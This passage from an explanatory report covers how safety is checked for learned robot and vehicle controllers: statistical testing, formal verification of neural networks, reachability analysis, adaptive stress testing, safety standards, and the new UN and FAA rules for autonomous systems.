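| Verifiers, random starts | 500 | 60.8 | 15.5 | 5.4 |
| Verifiers, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6 | 23.5 | 7.6 |

The vehicle met every requirement from random starts but missed two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should revise the training and test plans.

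Even the passing results are weaker than they look. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true rate of 57 per cent. The second requirement is that the vehicle spend no more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the test result is an average over missions, and an average of 16 is possible even if many missions exceed 20. A reviewer should look for any mismatch like this between what was measured and what is claimed, because more trials of the same kind would not fix it.

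The verifiers also built a simplified probability model from 5,000 further trials and used software to check the requirements against it. As printed, the formula for the first requirement is met only if at least 60 per cent of missions involve a collision, because it uses the wrong code for reaching the goal. The reported results suggest that the error is only in the paper, but a proof can be valid even when the formula it proves misstates the requirement.

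### What verifying a network proves

Testing covers the inputs that somebody tried. *Formal verification* covers every input in a chosen region, by calculating limits on what the network can output there. For a policy $f$, an observation $x_0$ and a largest sensor error $\varepsilon$, the statement to prove is

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\in Y,$$

where $Y$ is the set of acceptable commands and the left side means that no single reading is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a lidar robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The property is that "forward" never gets the highest score, whatever the noise within the bound.

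A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Suppose it turns a measured distance $d$, in metres, into a speed in metres per second:

$$v=\max(0,\,d-0.5)-\max(0,\,d-1.5).$$

If the lidar measures 0.9 m and can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, then $d$ lies between 0.8 and 1.0. The first term lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and the second is zero, so this one calculation shows that the speed never exceeds 0.5 m/s for any of the infinitely many values of $d$ in that range.

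Between 1.4 and 1.8 m, the same method gives limits that are too wide. The first term lies between 0.9 and 1.3 and the second between 0 and 0.3, so the method puts the speed between 0.6 and 1.3 m/s, while the true range is 0.9 to 1.0. The error comes from combining the largest first term with the smallest second term, although both depend on the same distance. A verifier can correct this by splitting the region at 1.5 m. Below 1.5 m, the second term is zero and the speed is $d-0.5$, while above it the distances cancel and the speed is 1.

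This splitting is called *branch and bound*. Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases. Good verifiers avoid most splits by calculating tight limits first.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest contest between programs that verify neural networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

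The size of the input region is more informative than the size of the network. One set of problems covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a robot on a warehouse floor. The contest's aircraft collision-avoidance networks are closer to navigation, but each has only 300 neurons and five inputs. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this involves a trade-off. One such network classified 83.5 per cent of small test images correctly, but a verifier could confirm for only 66 per cent of all the images that the classification was correct and would stay correct if every pixel changed slightly.

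Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 programs in the contest gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Ladner and colleagues want future programs to output proofs that other software can check. Such proofs would also be useful in a safety case.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, applied verification to policies for a wheeled robot, using small networks to keep the calculation manageable. They measured the share of states in which every command the policy could give, with sensor error up to a fixed bound, stayed within set safety margins. Their own policy had the highest share, 99.1 per cent, and collided in 1.7 per cent of runs.

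For the other policies, the share of states that passed verification predicted collisions poorly. A policy trained without a safety constraint passed in 98.4 per cent of states but collided in 15 per cent of runs, while another passed in 97.4 per cent of states and collided in only 4 per cent of runs. In a run of 100 steps, a 98.4 per cent share leaves one or two states unverified on average, and one bad command can cause a collision.

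For a fixed limit such as a top speed, a line of code that caps the command is simpler than a proof. Verification is more useful when the right limit depends on what the sensors measure.

### From one command to a whole drive

A policy that gives an acceptable command in each state can still get into trouble over many steps. Proving otherwise requires a model of the vehicle:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\delta\,\bigl(F(x_t)+B\,u(x_t)+\epsilon_t\bigr).$$

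Here $x_t$ is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, $u$ is the policy, $F$ and $B$ describe how the vehicle moves, $\epsilon_t$ is a bounded disturbance and $\delta$ is the time step. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and, at each time step, calculates a set that is certain to contain every possible next state. If none of these sets overlaps an obstacle, the vehicle can't hit one during the period the calculation covers.

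The calculated sets tend to grow faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose a robot with the two-neuron controller starts between 1.4 and 1.6 m from a wall. The controller commands between 0.9 and 1.0 m/s, so after a tenth of a second simple limits put the robot between 1.30 and 1.51 m away. The true range is 1.31 to 1.50 m. The calculated range has widened from 20 to 21 cm, while the true range has shrunk to 19 cm. If the calculated range widened by 5 per cent at every step, it would be more than eleven times as wide after 50 steps and would probably overlap an obstacle.

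In *Closing the Loop* (not the nuPlan paper of the same name), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce this growth by tracking how later states depend on earlier ones. Their program handled 10 of 12 standard problems, more than any of the five programs they compared it with. It proved the required property in six of the eight problems where it is true, and calculated the possible states in the four where it is false. No program succeeded with a four-rotor drone described by 12 numbers over 50 steps. An inconclusive result shows only that the limits were too loose, not that the drone is unsafe.

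### Why "no collision with any pedestrian" resists proof

None of those problems includes a pedestrian. A verifier needs a formula for the forbidden states, and *Closing the Loop* assumes that these states are known in advance for every time step, but pedestrians' future positions are not.

A guarantee that a robot will never collide with a person cannot hold for any controller if the person may move in any way, because someone can run into a robot that has already stopped. Engineers have to assume limits on how people move, as the safety filters do, or exclude collisions that the robot could not have avoided. If they exclude those collisions, their definition of "could not have avoided" has to account for the robot's approach speed.

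A "pedestrian" is also hard to define for a camera. A lidar obstacle can be defined as a set of distances, but no formula describes all images that contain a person, including one in a wheelchair, one carrying a mattress and one half hidden by a rack. Ladner and colleagues describe a workaround for an aircraft that taxis by camera, in which researchers joined the controller to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. The verifier then covers ranges of four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The proof applies only to images that the second network can generate, so someone still has to show that these include the images the real camera will record.

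A feasible proof might show that the robot stops before touching any object at least 7 cm wide that the lidar detects, if the object moves no faster than 1.6 m/s and the brakes meet their specification. Such a proof would be valuable, but the safety case would need other evidence that each of those conditions holds.

### Searching for failures

Where proof is out of reach, engineers can look for counterexamples. *Adaptive stress testing* uses a second learning program to control the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's steps. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the aim is to find the most likely failure, not just any failure. If $p(x_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$, the program looks for a run that ends in a collision and has the largest

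$$\sum_t\log p(x_t).$$

Suppose a robot hits someone if its detector misses the person in three consecutive frames, which has a probability of one in 1,000, or if the person sprints into its path, which has a probability of one in 100,000. A search for the most likely failure should report the missed detections, which are a hundred times as likely, so engineers know what to fix first. In an early application, researchers searched for the most likely ways that aircraft using a prototype collision-avoidance system could collide in mid-air.

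The search treats the policy as a black box, so it works with networks far too large to verify. It can also be much faster than random testing. If failures occupy a millionth of the possible test conditions, a million random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing them all. A directed search can follow near misses towards a crash, unless the policy performs well right up to the edge of a small failure region and so produces no near misses.

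Finding no failure therefore proves little by itself. The search may have stopped too early, or the simulator may lack the disturbance that would cause a failure. Some methods save time by using a fast approximate model to choose the tests. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) acknowledges that its results still depend on the initial quality of that model.

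Testers can also miss failures by searching in the wrong place. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) warns that testing only the most difficult tasks may expose no failures, and recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where the failures are. In the NavRL++ experiment, for example, the drone network without memory failed more often when nothing around it moved, a fault that a search among dense moving obstacles would miss. Engineers can measure how good a search is by planting known faults in a policy and counting how many the search finds.

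### What the standards ask

Standards give engineers a shared list of what a safety case should contain.

| Standard | Covers | Main demand | Difficulty with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a car's electronics and software | Trace each safety requirement through design, code and tests | No part of the network corresponds to one requirement |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a car that works as designed | Find the conditions in which sensors or algorithms fall short | Nobody can list them all, and retraining can add new ones |
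| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Justify the data, training and testing | In DRL, a simulator and a reward produce the data |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, especially driverless cars | A full safety case with independent assessment | It sets no crash rate that counts as safe |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Reliable detection of people, braking and speed control | It suits simple protective devices better than networks |
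| R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots in the US | Risk assessment of the robot and of its installation | A policy's behaviour in a new building is hard to predict |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Evidence about the data and the learning process | The 2024 edition leaves reinforcement learning for later |

ISO 26262 was written for programs in which different inputs run different lines of code, so engineers can measure how much of the program their tests have reached. A single image runs nearly every line of a neural network's code, so full coverage reveals almost nothing about the network's behaviour. ISO 21448 fits learned driving better because it covers hazards that arise without a fault in the ordinary sense, such as a policy misjudging a wet road.

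Guidance on data has to be adapted for reinforcement learning, so Imrie and colleagues apply the usual criteria for a data set to the simulator. The simulator has to reproduce real motion accurately, cover the operating conditions and supply the readings that the real sensors would. Training also has to bring the policy back to important situations often enough.

Under ISO 3691-4, testers check person detection with two cylinders, one about as thick as a leg and the other representing a body on the floor, so the standard doesn't have to define a person. This works for a scanner that reacts to any solid object. The test is less informative for a network trained to recognise people, which might ignore both cylinders but detect every worker, or stop for both but miss someone in a reflective coat.

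### What the law requires

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before use. NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, through the recalls and crash reports described earlier. States can require permits, as California does.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, sets conditions for official approval in countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is also open to countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, but it has no effect there until the country writes it into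 its own law.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The drafts relied more on these requirements than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of an earlier session. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that there is no single performance figure to meet. This approach suits learned systems because a fixed test might miss their failures, but it depends heavily on the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case.

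The proposed American rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, would have manufacturers declare that their drones meet standards accepted by the FAA. The rules are not final. *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (DLA Piper, 2025) gave April 2026 as the deadline under an executive order. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress.

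The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace. A drone could then rely less on detecting such aircraft, but their pilots would have to spot a small drone in time. The FAA reopened comments on this point in January 2026, and CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* lists detect-and-avoid systems among the subjects open for comment. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

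From 20 January 2027, the European Union's new Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to perform their safety function and have "self-evolving behaviour". The warehouse planner above probably falls outside this rule, because the scanner and the speed limit perform the safety functions. A network that prevented the robot from restarting against a person would be a safety component, but it is less clear whether it would count as self-evolving if its developers froze the weights before delivery.

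### Who should judge the case?

Companies have good reasons to write their own safety cases. They know the system, hold the driving data and can run billions of simulated miles. Waymo says it combines several kinds of measurement with expert judgement before each deployment. A fixed official test would quickly become outdated, and developers could train for it. Approval can also delay repairs. Waymo updated its whole fleet within two weeks in response to the school-bus fault. A three-month approval process would have kept the faulty software in use or forced the cars to stop driving.

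The company that evaluates the controller also profits if it passes. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its Driver risks "grading its own homework", but Waymo also makes the Critic. The school-bus recall shows the danger, since violations continued after the repair. An outside reviewer might have asked for harder tests first, though regulators often have less expertise than the companies and see only the evidence they request.

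In the UN approach, the manufacturer writes the safety case, and an authority decides under Regulation 185 whether to accept it. The international motoring federation FIA supports the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

Independent approval is most useful where a company could overlook the same problem in both its product and its tests. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the controller passed the developers' random trials, but the verifiers found a weakness by choosing a starting position near the obstacle. This supports independent approval, although one research team played both roles. Minor updates could go ahead under an approved process, with outside tests only for changes to the policy, the sensors or the operating conditions. For the warehouse robot,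 an assessor could choose the gaps where the dummy steps out and keep them secret from the developers until the day of the test.
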